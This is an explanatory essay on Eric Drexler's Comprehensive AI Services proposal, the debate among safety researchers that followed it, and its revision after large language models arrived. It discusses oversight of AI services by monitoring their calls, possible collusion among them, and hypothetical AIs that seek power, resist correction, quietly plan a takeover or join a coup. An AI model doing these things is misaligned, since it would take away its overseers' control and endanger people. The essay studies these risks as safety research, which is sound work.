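# Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services: the 2019 proposal, its critics, and how it fared once AI agents arrived

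## What did Drexler's 2019 report claim?

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a model of how artificial intelligence could come to outperform people at every kind of intellectual work without any single machine doing all of it. In the model, general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of AI systems. Each does a limited job, and for some that job is building further systems. Eric Drexler, whose earlier subject was nanotechnology, presented the model in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of some 210 pages from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity. The report came out in January 2019, about a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, but Drexler had been sharing the text with AI safety researchers since December 2016.

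### The machine in the older picture

Earlier writing on superintelligence mostly assumed one machine with a goal of its own. The technical version of this machine is a utility maximiser. A utility function assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, higher for better. For each action it could take, the machine multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total:

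expected utility of action a = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern lends support to this abstraction. If an agent's choices meet a few reasonable conditions of consistency, the agent behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler disputes the inference that any very intelligent machine would end up as this kind of agent, whatever its builders had in mind. He argues that the theorem's conditions are so weak that even a system that never acts, or acts only once, satisfies them.

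The case for the danger rests on instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any open-ended goal gives a capable agent reason to seek resources, preserve itself and resist correction. Drexler takes his version from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists five such subgoals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. In an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, even a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess has a reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. According to an old idea, such a machine could also redesign itself, with each version building a better one. People might then face a superhuman opponent with no comparable tools of their own.

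In a 2018 London talk with the same title as the report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler gave a history of how people came to picture advanced AI as a rational agent. He said that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so people started from humans, the intelligent systems they knew, and abstracted from there. By 2018, he argued, people had better evidence because they could look at real AI systems and how they were made.

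### Research as a collection of tasks

Drexler notes that AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks. He argues that if advances in AI will let people gradually automate all human tasks, they will also let people automate the parts of AI research that humans still do. The better AI that results would then speed up the next round of advances.

Some of this was already happening. Researchers had programs that searched for good neural network designs, tuned training settings, and discovered improved training algorithms. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected they would for some time.

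He calls the resulting loop recursive technology improvement. No system in it has to rewrite itself or be good at everything. One tool designs chips, another proposes network architectures, and a third builds benchmarks. He argues that a single self-improving agent would be harder to engineer. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," he writes, so the agent would have to contain every function of the research process and also run autonomously.

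The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which most people who worry about superintelligence already accept. If that premise holds, even very fast progress does not require a self-modifying agent. The argument does not show that people won't build one anyway, or that the transition will be slow or comfortable. Drexler thinks that people could set the direction of basic research and monitor its products from outside the loop without slowing it down.

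### Services, and services that make services

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in a post also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave a concise definition of "service", its central term. An AI system is a service if it performs a particular task, has to produce a result of limited scope, and has limited time and resources to do so. The client may be a person or another program. For example, the vision system in a self-driving car serves the rest of the car. The definition excludes open-ended goals but allows for agents. In the London talk, Drexler called a self-driving car an agent, since it plans and acts in the world, and counted it among the services people want.

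Drexler calls the collection of services "comprehensive" because it includes the service of making new services, which lets it extend itself to any task. A fixed set of bounded services would always leave out some job that somebody wants done. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides from the same month, sums this up in the slogan that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

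This only works if learning and competence can be separated, and Drexler thinks the standard definitions of superintelligence fail to distinguish them. People call a child intelligent for being able to learn, and an expert intelligent for being able to solve hard problems now. An expert who could no longer form new long-term memories would still be an expert. Software developers routinely separate the two, since a training process does the learning and the product can stay fixed until the next release. The development process can therefore have the capacity to acquire any skill, while each product has the skills its job requires and stays fixed so that developers can test it.

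Drexler also argues that pooling data is cheaper than having each system learn alone. A fleet of N self-driving cars that pools its data gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost, so a car that learned only from its own driving could not compete.

### Translation, and a job nobody has done before

The report's recurring example is language translation. A translation system takes in one string of characters and puts out another, but to do this very well it needs broad knowledge, including chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook and history and human motives to translate a novel. Systems at the time were moving toward this. Google's 2016 translator was trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a single model with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) handled twelve language pairs nearly as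 well as the best specialised models. Its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were close together, whatever the language.

A translation system with superhuman knowledge would still only be translating the text in front of it. Extra computers or protection against shutdown could help only after the translation was finished, when nothing counts towards the system's goal, so planning to get them would waste computing time. Developers also don't need to write a formal definition of translation or a list of forbidden acts, because the training data, scoring and resource limits together determine the task.

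This example suits Drexler's argument about as well as any he could have picked, because the task is already divided into short episodes and the output is only text. He admits that it is an open question how many other tasks share these features. He also warns that applying the same breadth of understanding to unconstrained profit-making by autonomous corporations, a use that plainly would not share them, "could engender enormous risks".

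A request takes more steps to fulfill when no existing service covers it. Suppose a client wants depth maps made from photographs of Martian terrain. A consulting service first finds out what the client needs, such as the resolution and the speed. The system then represents the request as a vector, a long list of numbers giving its position in a "task space" where similar tasks lie close together. Each existing service covers a region of this space. If a nearby service does something similar, such as making depth maps of deserts on Earth, a development service can adapt that system to Mars. If nothing is near enough, the request goes to a broader and slower service that trains new systems for a whole family of tasks and, if needed, to research services that search for new architectures, training methods and data. Testing, deployment and upgrades follow.

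Drexler offered the task space primarily as a way of thinking and secondarily as a design. Some of the technology to build it already existed. One search method could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors within milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. It was uncertain whether the method would match tasks to AI systems as well as it matched shoppers to products.

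### What would a unitary agent add?

Drexler sees little need for a single system that can do everything. Armies, firms and patients want particular tasks done well, and no single task requires every skill at once. He expects broad systems to consist of narrower ones, much as a company employs separate chemists and accountants. Specialised parts also carry knowledge from one setting to another. A driving system trained only on roads will have encountered few children chasing balls, but a general model of human behaviour could have learned about them from playgrounds. He notes that specialisation can emerge even within one task. In a translation network built from thousands of small "expert" networks, the experts came to handle different parts of the work during training, without anyone assigning their roles.

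The obvious challenge to this was end-to-end training, in which one system learns a whole task directly. Drexler accepts that it is powerful for a given task but doubts that it makes sense for all tasks together. In the London talk, he asked what the reward could be for a single learner meant to master organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

Drexler grants that competition might push people to hand over control of fast tactical decisions such as missile defence. But he expects leaders to keep the final choice on strategy, because strategic decisions are slower and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

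Drexler makes a similar argument about timing. Before a machine could turn itself into a superintelligence, it would have to be good at building AI. Its developers would already have weaker versions, know how to run them, and naturally use them for ordinary development work. So high-level services "will (or readily could)" arrive before unitary agents, and people could use them to prepare defences that later agents could not overcome. The qualification "or readily could" matters because showing that people could build the services first does not show that they will, or that they will use the interval well. He also thinks it likely that someone will build a unitary agent unless others actively prevent it.

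### Why services would be easier to control

The safety argument begins with another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The thesis is usually cited to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that its goal might equally be limited in scope. Instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and he argues that essentially all practical tasks, including building and upgrading services, are bounded or can be.

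The collection of services as a whole still shows something like the convergent goals. Useful programs stay in service, research improves technology, and systems that provide value attract resources. Drexler compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light, and says that, like the tendencies of an economy, they don't amount to a single will. Services can also have opposed jobs, with one proposing plans and another criticizing them, and there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one function.

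Drexler argues that optimisation should help as well, because designing hard for one purpose strips out what other purposes need. A racing car, for example, cannot carry a load of passengers. Training that penalises wasted computation should likewise remove knowledge and planning that the task does not use. Such components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This depends on somebody choosing a bounded objective and setting penalties for resource use and side effects, since optimisation will not make those choices.

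Drexler proposes controlling AI systems through the connections between their components, which doesn't depend on understanding the inside of a neural network. Developers can limit what information a component receives, decide whether it keeps any memory between tasks, and monitor which other services it calls. For example, a system that organises food production will call services for preparing and delivering food. If it starts calling services for synthesising neurotoxins, a monitor can raise an alarm without deciphering its internal calculations. Components can also check one another. He argues that collusion among them would be fragile where there are many of them, with different knowledge and no memory of earlier rounds, and where any one critic can spoil the deception.

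Drexler also proposes predictive models of human approval. Such a model learns from news, fiction, court records and advice columns to predict what people would think of a described action and its results. It takes no action itself, but a planning service consults it and drops the options that people would find appalling. The check covers only consequences that a person or system has predicted, so it can miss unforeseen harm.

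### A forecast, a recommendation and a list of risks

In his slides, Drexler calls the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He describes how developers already work and where that leads, and argues that they should deliberately keep to this pattern because it is safer and need not slow them down. This mixture makes the model awkward to test, because if companies build unitary agents, that counts against the forecast but not the advice.

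Keeping to the pattern would not guarantee safety either. Section 14 of the report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". People could use powerful services to build dangerous agents, and malicious users would have better tools. Other services might disrupt employment and privacy, or harm people while pleasing them, as addictive games do. A set of connected services might begin to act like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler finds it especially difficult to address the case where people deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

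### The five claims

Drexler's case rests on five claims, and evidence can support one while weakening another. Early readers disputed claims 2 and 3 in particular.

1. General ability will come from composing many specialised services (sections 15, 17, 38 and 39).
2. Services at a superintelligent level can precede unitary agents (sections 11, 29 and 32).
3. Unitary agents offer no compelling value over services (sections 12 and 13).
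4. People can automate AI research without a self-improving agent (sections 1 and 10).
5. Bounded tasks and structured systems keep the behaviour of AI bounded (sections 8, 9, 19 and 21).

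## What did its first readers accept and reject?

Most readers encountered the report through a summary that Rohin Shah posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2019. He wrote it because he found the original "gargantuan", and he concentrated on the earlier chapters, which he thought contained the core model. He had read the report three or four times by then because, he later explained, he had a lot of trouble understanding it.

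Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter, his regular digest of safety research, that Drexler's ideas had long informed his views and that he "broadly" accepted them. He was less sure what researchers should do differently as a result, since methods for teaching an AI system what people want, such as preference learning, help developers specify a service's job as well as an agent's goal. Two years later he ranked Drexler's model among the top twenty things the field had produced, though he thought the monolithic machine Drexler argued against was a bit of a strawman.

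Even careful readers disagreed about what the report predicted. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Book Review* (2019) that human researchers would still have to apply the insights of AI research services, and that automating every part of the work would be nobody's first choice. In Shah's summary, automated research sets off an intelligence explosion before anyone builds a unitary agent. Shah's reading was closer to the text, because Drexler titled his first section "R&D automation provides the most direct path to an intelligence explosion".

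### Systems that learn or plan while they run

Drexler found it reassuring that learning and competence are separate, because a finished product can stay fixed. Shah thought this overlooked the case that worries people, in which some systems learn how to learn and keep learning in use. Even a system whose training has ended could run its own planning process if it has an external memory.

Commenters under his post debated whether a capable system could be contained. Donald Hobson argued that any box around one is full of holes and that nobody knows how to recognise them all. Another commenter, ESRogs, replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, could presumably become far better at Go without ever deciding to break out into the physical world for more computing power. Shah argued from Drexler's model that a system needs experience to become good at anything, including escape.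 Its first clumsy attempt would not help with its task, so training would steer it away from trying again. Hobson replied that a system so easily stuck would not be very intelligent, since people can sometimes devise a complicated plan and carry it out on the first try.

Two years later, Shah had moved towards Hobson's side, writing in a review comment that he agreed even more with the original objection. He argued that a system could learn to take over the world without trying and failing. It could make a plan, read genetics textbooks if the plan called for a pandemic, and wait until it was confident of success. It would still have to learn before it could act, as Drexler says, but people might not notice the learning. Shah continued to use the distinction between learning and competence, but it no longer reassured him much. That weakens claim 5, that bounded tasks and structured systems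 keep behaviour bounded.

### Would one integrated system work better?

Shah's other disagreement was about end-to-end training. He thought deep learning had shown that training a whole system end to end, wherever people can manage it, works better than joining separate parts. This had happened in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be happening in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches are available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a unitary agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. So he accepted most of claim 2, about the order of arrival, and rejected claim 3, that unitary agents offer no compelling value.

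Drexler replied by email, and Shah posted extracts with his permission. Drexler argued that the belief that agents are naturally more integrated, flexible or efficient comes from "an illusion of simplicity". As in the report, he objected that hiding a mechanism in a box doesn't remove it. He added that flexible computation for a bounded task is simply useful, however far ahead the system plans and however much it must know.

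This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent needs fewer working parts, but it doesn't quite answer Shah's point. An end-to-end system may contain as much mechanism as a collection of services, but training finds the parts and the connections between them, whereas Drexler would have developers lay out the connections. The question is which process finds the better arrangement, and the fact that the system is opaque doesn't settle that.

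After the exchange, Shah divided the dispute into two questions. The first was whether AI systems will be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque. He disagreed with Drexler on this, because he expected integrated systems gradually to replace services at each task as data, computing power and model size grew. The second was whether integrated systems will pursue long-term goals, and he wasn't sure he and Drexler disagreed about that. He thought it reasonable to expect systems specialised for bounded tasks, which would not search broadly for long-term plans, but he still worried about "inner optimizers", systems that develop goals of their own during training. A reader can therefore reject Drexler's modular architecture and still think he was right about goals.

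A commenter named jvmncs doubted that the first question needed a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a text classifier, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation system all use one language model. Each could pass its errors back to the shared model, improving it for all three. The services would stay separate while part of the network trained end to end. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to read as the services adapted to one another. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* notes that foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, arrived after the report. They gave this argument much better evidence.

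In his later review, Shah restated his position. For each task, he argued, an integrated system outperforms a structured one once it has enough data, model capacity and computing power, and harder tasks need more of all three. At any given time, structured systems therefore perform the most complex tasks. Integrated systems gradually take those over, while people find still harder tasks for structured ones. He expected this pattern to hold until AI was a little past human level. Drexler could therefore be right for years about the most complex tasks of the time, even if integrated systems later took over each of them.

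### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, reached similar conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) before reading Shah's summary. He had discussed the model with Drexler several times over the preceding months. He was sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For instance, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do.

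He objected that developers would struggle either to make each powerful service safe or to combine weak services into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks are hard to divide neatly among weak services. Ngo gave the example of writing his own critique. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays. That impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would divide up the understanding of an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with one that wrote essays.

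Ngo accepted modularity itself, though it doesn't make a system safe, just as having a brain divided into lobes doesn't make a person safe. He objected to the requirement that people specify each module's role, or at least be able to understand it. He argued that people aren't clever enough to know what the best cognitive structures look like, so a training process that is free to find its own will outcompete one that isn't.

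Ngo also noted that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging them saves effort. It would save more if the merged system could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person does, because developers would not have to keep retraining it. Such a system would be the general agent that safety researchers worry about. But Ngo later argued in *AGIs as collectives* that people who trained a single such system would copy it many times to get more work done, and would let the copies share what they learned. The result would be a population of AI systems, as in Drexler's model, but each system would be a generalist.

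In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) noted that the critics agreed with Drexler that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than the insides. They differed over how large the natural "lumps" would be. Hanson thought the critics were repeating the mistake of Marx and Engels, who had expected a monopolist to dominate each industry. That didn't happen, partly because smaller firms tend to be more efficient. A firm does better to make something itself only when the work needs tight coordination with its core decisions, or when a workable contract with an outsider is hard to write. Hanson accused AI risk writers of treating the history of business and software as irrelevant, and pointed out that even the best machine learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure.

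Hanson's rule only partly supports Drexler. By that rule, the job of making depth maps from photographs can be split up, but "understand this 210-page report and tell the essay writer what matters" can't, because nobody could write a workable contract for it. How far the rule supports Drexler depends on how much valuable work resembles each job, which nobody had measured in 2019. Shah, replying to Ngo, agreed that decomposability was the crux.

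Peter McCluskey (2019), in *Drexler on AI Risk*, proposed testing Drexler's claim about modularity by counting the independently trained machine learning modules in a self-driving car. He expected more than ten if Drexler was right and fewer if Drexler was wrong. McCluskey looked briefly for the number but couldn't find it.

### Who makes the decisions?

Even if each service is bounded, something has to combine them to do unfamiliar jobs, and Ngo doubted that this overseer could be bounded too. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning ability, and would probably have to run for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services as tools. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services, which again raises the question of whether the task can be divided.

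Ngo saw no reason for a company to keep a human chief executive once that person couldn't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on the way another system implements it. The narrow systems would merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and somebody might tell it to "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

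Shah replied that keeping a person in charge need not slow things down much, because the AI adviser would do most of the thinking and the person would only check that the plan made sense. Ngo answered that the AI system would then be the chief executive and the human would be the board of directors, ready to stop it. Shah pointed out that people have significant control over chief executives compared with what they could expect to have over a superintelligence with a long-term goal. Shah's point is fair, but a board's control is much weaker than what Drexler described, where leaders choose among options.

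The essayist Gwern had made the economic case earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He used "tool AI" to mean a system that only supplies information, leaving people to decide what to do with it. He applied Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up all the others. If a human overseer accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. A trading system in which the human causes half the delay can therefore become at most twice as fast. People may also stop adding much accuracy. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

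Gwern also argued that agency makes a system better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to compute will get better results from less data and computation. Neither of Gwern's arguments directly counters Drexler's proposal, because his services may act in the world and need not leave every step to a person. When a commenter raised Gwern's essay, Shah replied that separate services could improve the collection's cognition, so it would get that benefit without becoming an agent. But he still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

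Alexander wondered how long cognition and agency would stay separate. Animals actively direct their attention even in basic perception, but AI systems had so far solved very hard problems without directing theirs in an agent-like way. He also asked whether agents might be easier to produce. Training general reasoners in simulated worlds, much as AlphaZero trained by playing itself, looks a little like evolution and might create unintended drives.

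Alexander's third puzzle was work with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. Drexler accepted that such work might require new architectures that reason across many domains and learn as they go, but denied that these had to be agents. Alexander thought that if services were less effective than agents, there would be pressure to build agents eventually. He knew Drexler disagreed but wrote that he didn't understand why.

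### Would there be time to prepare?

Claim 2 drew the longest argument. In section 32, Drexler counts on a period of "unopposed preparation" for building defences against unitary agents. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked where such a period would come from, since as soon as the services existed, someone could combine a few of them into an agent or use them to design one.

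Shah, answering as he thought Drexler would, said that nobody would gain much from building an agent, since the services could already do whatever it could. Dai found this hard to reconcile with section 32. He reasoned that if an agent added so little power, the world could rely on the same policing and military defence it would need against people armed with services. He suspected that the supposed delay rested on Drexler's remark that building an agent was widely thought to require conceptual breakthroughs. Comprehensive services would also require breakthroughs, and Dai saw no reason to expect the ones for agents to come last.

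Shah himself argued that all current techniques produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and that nobody knew how to use them to build a system that plans over a very long period. Dai answered with the example of a planning service asked for a way to cure cancer. The service is bounded because it finishes when it delivers the plan, but the plan might still involve deceiving people or causing human extinction. A developer in a hurry could remove whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and have a machine carry them out directly. Shah admitted that he had said the wrong thing. He said the dangerous subgoals would be in the plan, "one level up" from the service, where he felt people could deal with them more easily, though he couldn't really say why.

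Dai then asked whether this was an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue convincingly. Shah agreed that it was a crux and that the arguments were "not sufficiently strong that everyone should believe Eric's position", though he thought the report did support it in unfamiliar language. He listed the relevant sections, but Dai found that most of them argue only that agents won't come before services, which doesn't show that they will come noticeably later. Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor, and connect that to the internet.

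Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call the result a unitary agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. Its operators could also read each plan, or check it against a model of human approval, before carrying it out. These are advantages for a careful operator, but the exchange didn't answer Dai's question, which was about a reckless one.

McCluskey looked for one in section 27, on strategic decisions. At first he thought Drexler meant that "cure cancer" was too broad a goal to give to software at all. People would break it into narrower tasks and check each one, so that no system could misjudge human wishes and offer, say, mind uploading as the cure. McCluskey guessed that the checking might delay a cure by hours to months, a delay he expected most people to accept. On rereading, he noticed that Drexler gives "senior human decision makers" a planning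 service powerful enough to produce plans with dangerously broad goals. Presumably they would restrict access to it.

That only works if fairly responsible organisations develop such services well before anyone else has equally powerful AI, which McCluskey found plausible but counted among the weakest parts of the analysis. Drexler's estimate that existing supercomputers had about as much raw computing power as a human brain made McCluskey more nervous, since it meant that smaller and less cautious groups might also develop such AI. He later said he was about 85% confident in Drexler's claims about modularity, but only about 55% confident that human oversight could be fast enough to compete with agents. Overall, he was around 50% confident that services plus a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

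Dai also worried about the order in which services would arrive. He wanted AI systems to protect people from their own errors, for example by predicting how disruptive a new technology would be, and he was disappointed that Drexler gave such problems three short paragraphs. Shah suggested that services could do this work. Dai doubted that developers could train a service to make such predictions from so few historical cases, and if a general reasoner could manage without them, the world would already have moved past the services model. Services that improve safety might therefore come late, when it would be hard to keep people away from simpler and riskier ones. Shah replied that this seemed right and that he didn't think anyone was arguing against it.

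### Which risk deserves the work?

Ngo argued that even if services came first, technical researchers should mostly go on studying agents with unbounded goals. He expected people to build such agents eventually, and didn't trust global coordination to prevent it. He also thought that a collection of services was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and the bigger risk leaves more room for improvement. The gain from safety work is the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction removed:

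- cutting a 50% risk by a tenth: 50% × 0.1 = 5 percentage points
- cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths: 5% × 0.9 = 4.5 percentage points

Removing the 5% risk entirely would only match the alternative. The percentages are illustrative, and Ngo acknowledged that the conclusion would change if research on services were significantly more tractable. He was less confident in this argument than in his others. It also assumes that both kinds of superintelligence will exist, so it is less persuasive to anyone who thinks services could keep agents from being a threat.

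Shah thought that outcome possible but unlikely. He put the chance of getting both powerful enough services and good enough global coordination at perhaps 5%, a number he called completely made up. He still saw a case for more work on services because, by his count, one person was working on them, compared with tens to hundreds working on agents.

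## How was the proposal revised after large language models?

In 2019 Shah and Ngo predicted that integrated systems would gradually displace separate ones. By 2023 a single large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, could translate, write software and discuss the law. That year Drexler reviewed 28 of the report's 40 sections and noted how each had fared. He thought his abstract model fitted the new situation "quite well", even though the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

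### What Drexler gave up

Drexler had expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, but a single general language model supplies many. This weakened section 13, where he argued that a unitary agent would be more complicated to build than specialised systems, because training had put many functions into one system without anyone designing them separately. He wrote that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)". Section 13 was one of the two sections supporting claim 3, that unitary agents offer no compelling value.

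Drexler also wrote that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them even though services had made them less worth building. He still saw the world of 2023 as a world of services, so claim 2 survived as a claim that services come before general agents. But if agents are easier to develop, there may be less time between the two to prepare defences, and Dai had already doubted that there would be much.

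His third concession concerned safety. In 2019 he relied on bounded goals to remove a system's reasons for seeking power. But language models learn to continue text that people wrote, and can take on the character of almost anyone in it. Drexler pointed out that such a model could act out the worst behaviour of an imagined AI "regardless of rational considerations", and could also assist people who want power. Bounded goals don't protect against a system that seeks power because it is playing a character who does. He called this update "far from reassuring", and it weakens claim 5.

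### What he kept

Other parts of the report held up well. Drexler had separated learning from competence, and the two were even more separate in language models than he had expected, because the models learned a great deal about the world without acting in it. He now saw less need for the training in simulated worlds that had worried Alexander, since a model could get general knowledge from text and then learn particular tasks in small steps.

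Claim 4, on automating AI research, held up best. Developers were using language models to write and filter training data for other language models, and to grade those models' answers in place of human raters, without any system having to modify itself. The fast, fully recursive progress that the report also discusses had not happened yet, as Drexler acknowledged. He could also say that his predictive models of human approval now existed, because a planning system can use a language model to predict that people would object to compulsory brain surgery. He added that consulting the law would help too, since "most AI nightmares involve felonies."

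Drexler kept the conclusion of claim 1 but changed the argument for it. Developers adapt a general model to a job by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or by giving it instructions, and the adapted version is usually cheaper and more reliable at that job. "Generality facilitates specialization," he wrote. The services would then be roles that a general model fills, whereas the report had mostly described separately built systems.

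He did not change his position on claim 3. He knew of "no persuasive argument" that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer, and attributed continued interest in them to inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. Commenters offered him better reasons. One said that services meet the needs of the productive economy, but not those of an individual who wants more dollars in the bank with little or no supervision of how they got there. This objection is hard to dismiss, because the 2019 report had itself singled out open-ended money-making as an especially difficult case. Another commenter expected people to build unitary agents for their economic and military power, and wanted trustworthy "guardian" agents in place to oppose the bad ones, since a committee of services would take longer to observe, decide and act.

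### The cost of starting from scratch

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, thought the report had missed something more basic. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* he described the impression it had left on him, which he allowed might not be what Drexler intended. Companies would train a separate model for each task in the economy, cheapest tasks first, and automation would spread slowly like a wave. Barnett argued that this would be extremely wasteful once training becomes expensive, and he made up some costs to show why. Suppose it takes $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to a task costs another $1 billion. For N tasks the bills are:

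- separate models: N × $1,000 billion
- one general model: $999 billion + N × $1 billion

The first task costs $1 trillion whether the tasks use separate models or a shared one. With a shared model, each further task costs a thousandth of that, so ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion.

Barnett concluded that automation could go quickly from almost nothing to almost everything, in one big "lump" of the kind Hanson had argued against. The speed would depend on how much more computing power a model needs to do nearly all valuable jobs than to do a few. He guessed between 100,000 and 10 billion times more, and expected a fast takeoff if the lower figure was right, though not one in which a single machine improved itself past everybody else. He also expected only a few firms to survive at the top, because a developer whose training runs were a hundred times smaller than the leader's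 would have almost no customers. Since most important AI systems would be built from a handful of base models, a flaw in one of those could appear throughout the economy, but he thought that having so few developers to supervise might roughly offset this risk.

A commenter was less sure that it would. Engineers protect a system against faulty parts by adding spares, which works only if the parts don't all fail together. An army that used several unrelated AI systems could survive a fault that led one of them to attempt a coup. If the systems all came from the same base model, they might all have the fault.

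Barnett still expected specialisation, for a reason close to Drexler's. Large general models are expensive to run, so a company that only wants translation will shrink its model until it can do little else, whereas an AI chief executive might benefit from being as general as possible. He presented this as an update to Drexler's proposal, not a refutation. One reader remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building, which would mean the report never depended on a dispersed industry. Barnett accepted that the proposal allowed for concentration, but said that foundation models made it nearly certain.

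Another commenter thought the proposal had a more serious problem. This commenter took Drexler's world to be safe partly because people would hand over control slowly, one well-understood system at a time, and partly because specialised businesses would already be better than any general AI at whatever it might try. Foundation models probably removed both conditions. The commenter also asked who would find all the uses for a general model. If the AI does it, the result is central planning by AI. A developer would need products for ten thousand different uses. If customers do it, some of them will set the model to work autonomously, as people were already trying to do with GPT-4. The commenter suggested that Drexler might reply that a model told to get rich would try the standard strategies along with a million others and earn an ordinary return. That is a reasonable answer about profits,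 but it doesn't help much with crime, where the outcome depends on whether, for instance, banks can detect fraud as easily as criminals with the same models can commit it.

### Are a million copies one AI?

Barnett had credited Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems where others expected one huge system acting as a unit. A commenter objected that this was backwards, because everyone, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the single-agent picture, had always assumed that an advanced AI would copy itself. The commenter argued that the important question was whether the copies differed from one another. Copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and more or less the same values, and OpenAI upgraded them all together, so the commenter saw no basis for rival factions. Drexler had described separate services that people combine like software products, but the commenter said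 the field had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models".

Barnett agreed that the sameness of the copies counted against Drexler. But he denied that they acted as a unit, since GPT-4 did not plot with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals. He saw it as a bounded service, "exactly what Drexler was talking about". He added that a copy's values depend partly on its instructions. He also argued that general ability doesn't rule out a division of labour, because human assistants are also highly general and still do separate jobs.

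The commenter and Barnett were mostly measuring different things. The commenter was right that the systems were alike, but Barnett was also right that they coordinated little in 2023. Whether similar systems coordinate depends on where their goals come from. The commenter expected companies to train goals into the model, where all copies would share them, while Barnett put more weight on each user's instructions. They discussed making forecasts or bets and reassessing in two years. The commenter said millions of fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast, but did not expect that to happen.

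Barnett and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have a related argument in *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*. Kokotajlo said nobody had known whether AI systems would first learn to understand the world or to act in it over long periods. Understanding had come first, and he thought this was probably good news. But he feared that systems would start to resist correction only when they became competent agents, leaving little time to respond. Barnett expected agency to increase gradually enough for people to see such problems coming.

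### Open agency

By the time of his review, Drexler had already adapted the proposal to language models. In *The Open Agency Model* (February 2023), he argued that people should apply AI to large and consequential tasks through "open agencies" rather than opaque, unitary agents. An open agency is an organisation of AI systems with separate roles, in which people guide the work and delegate much of the planning and all of the routine execution. A month later, *Role Architectures* added that language models are well suited to this because one model can readily play many roles. This makes the design easy to build, but it depends on the same trait that worried Drexler in his review, that a model will act out whatever character its instructions describe.

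Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives the fullest short account of the revised proposal. It starts from how human institutions already handle projects that no single person understands, such as sending spacecraft to the Moon. Suppose a space agency wants to land a crew there and has AI systems far better than its engineers.

Several models first propose competing mission plans, while others look for flaws in them. One plan might use a single large rocket and another might assemble the craft in orbit. The agency can reject any plan, and the model that wrote a rejected plan has no further role. People then choose a plan with advice from AI systems, which point out problems and explain the trade-offs between cost, time and risk to the crew. The agency splits the chosen plan into bounded jobs, such as designing an engine valve or testing the landing software. Each job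 goes to a system with a fixed budget and limited authority, which is judged only on whether it finishes the job cheaply and on time. Other systems monitor the results throughout. If the valve fails its tests, the problem goes back to the planners, and the people in charge may change the schedule or even the aim of the mission.

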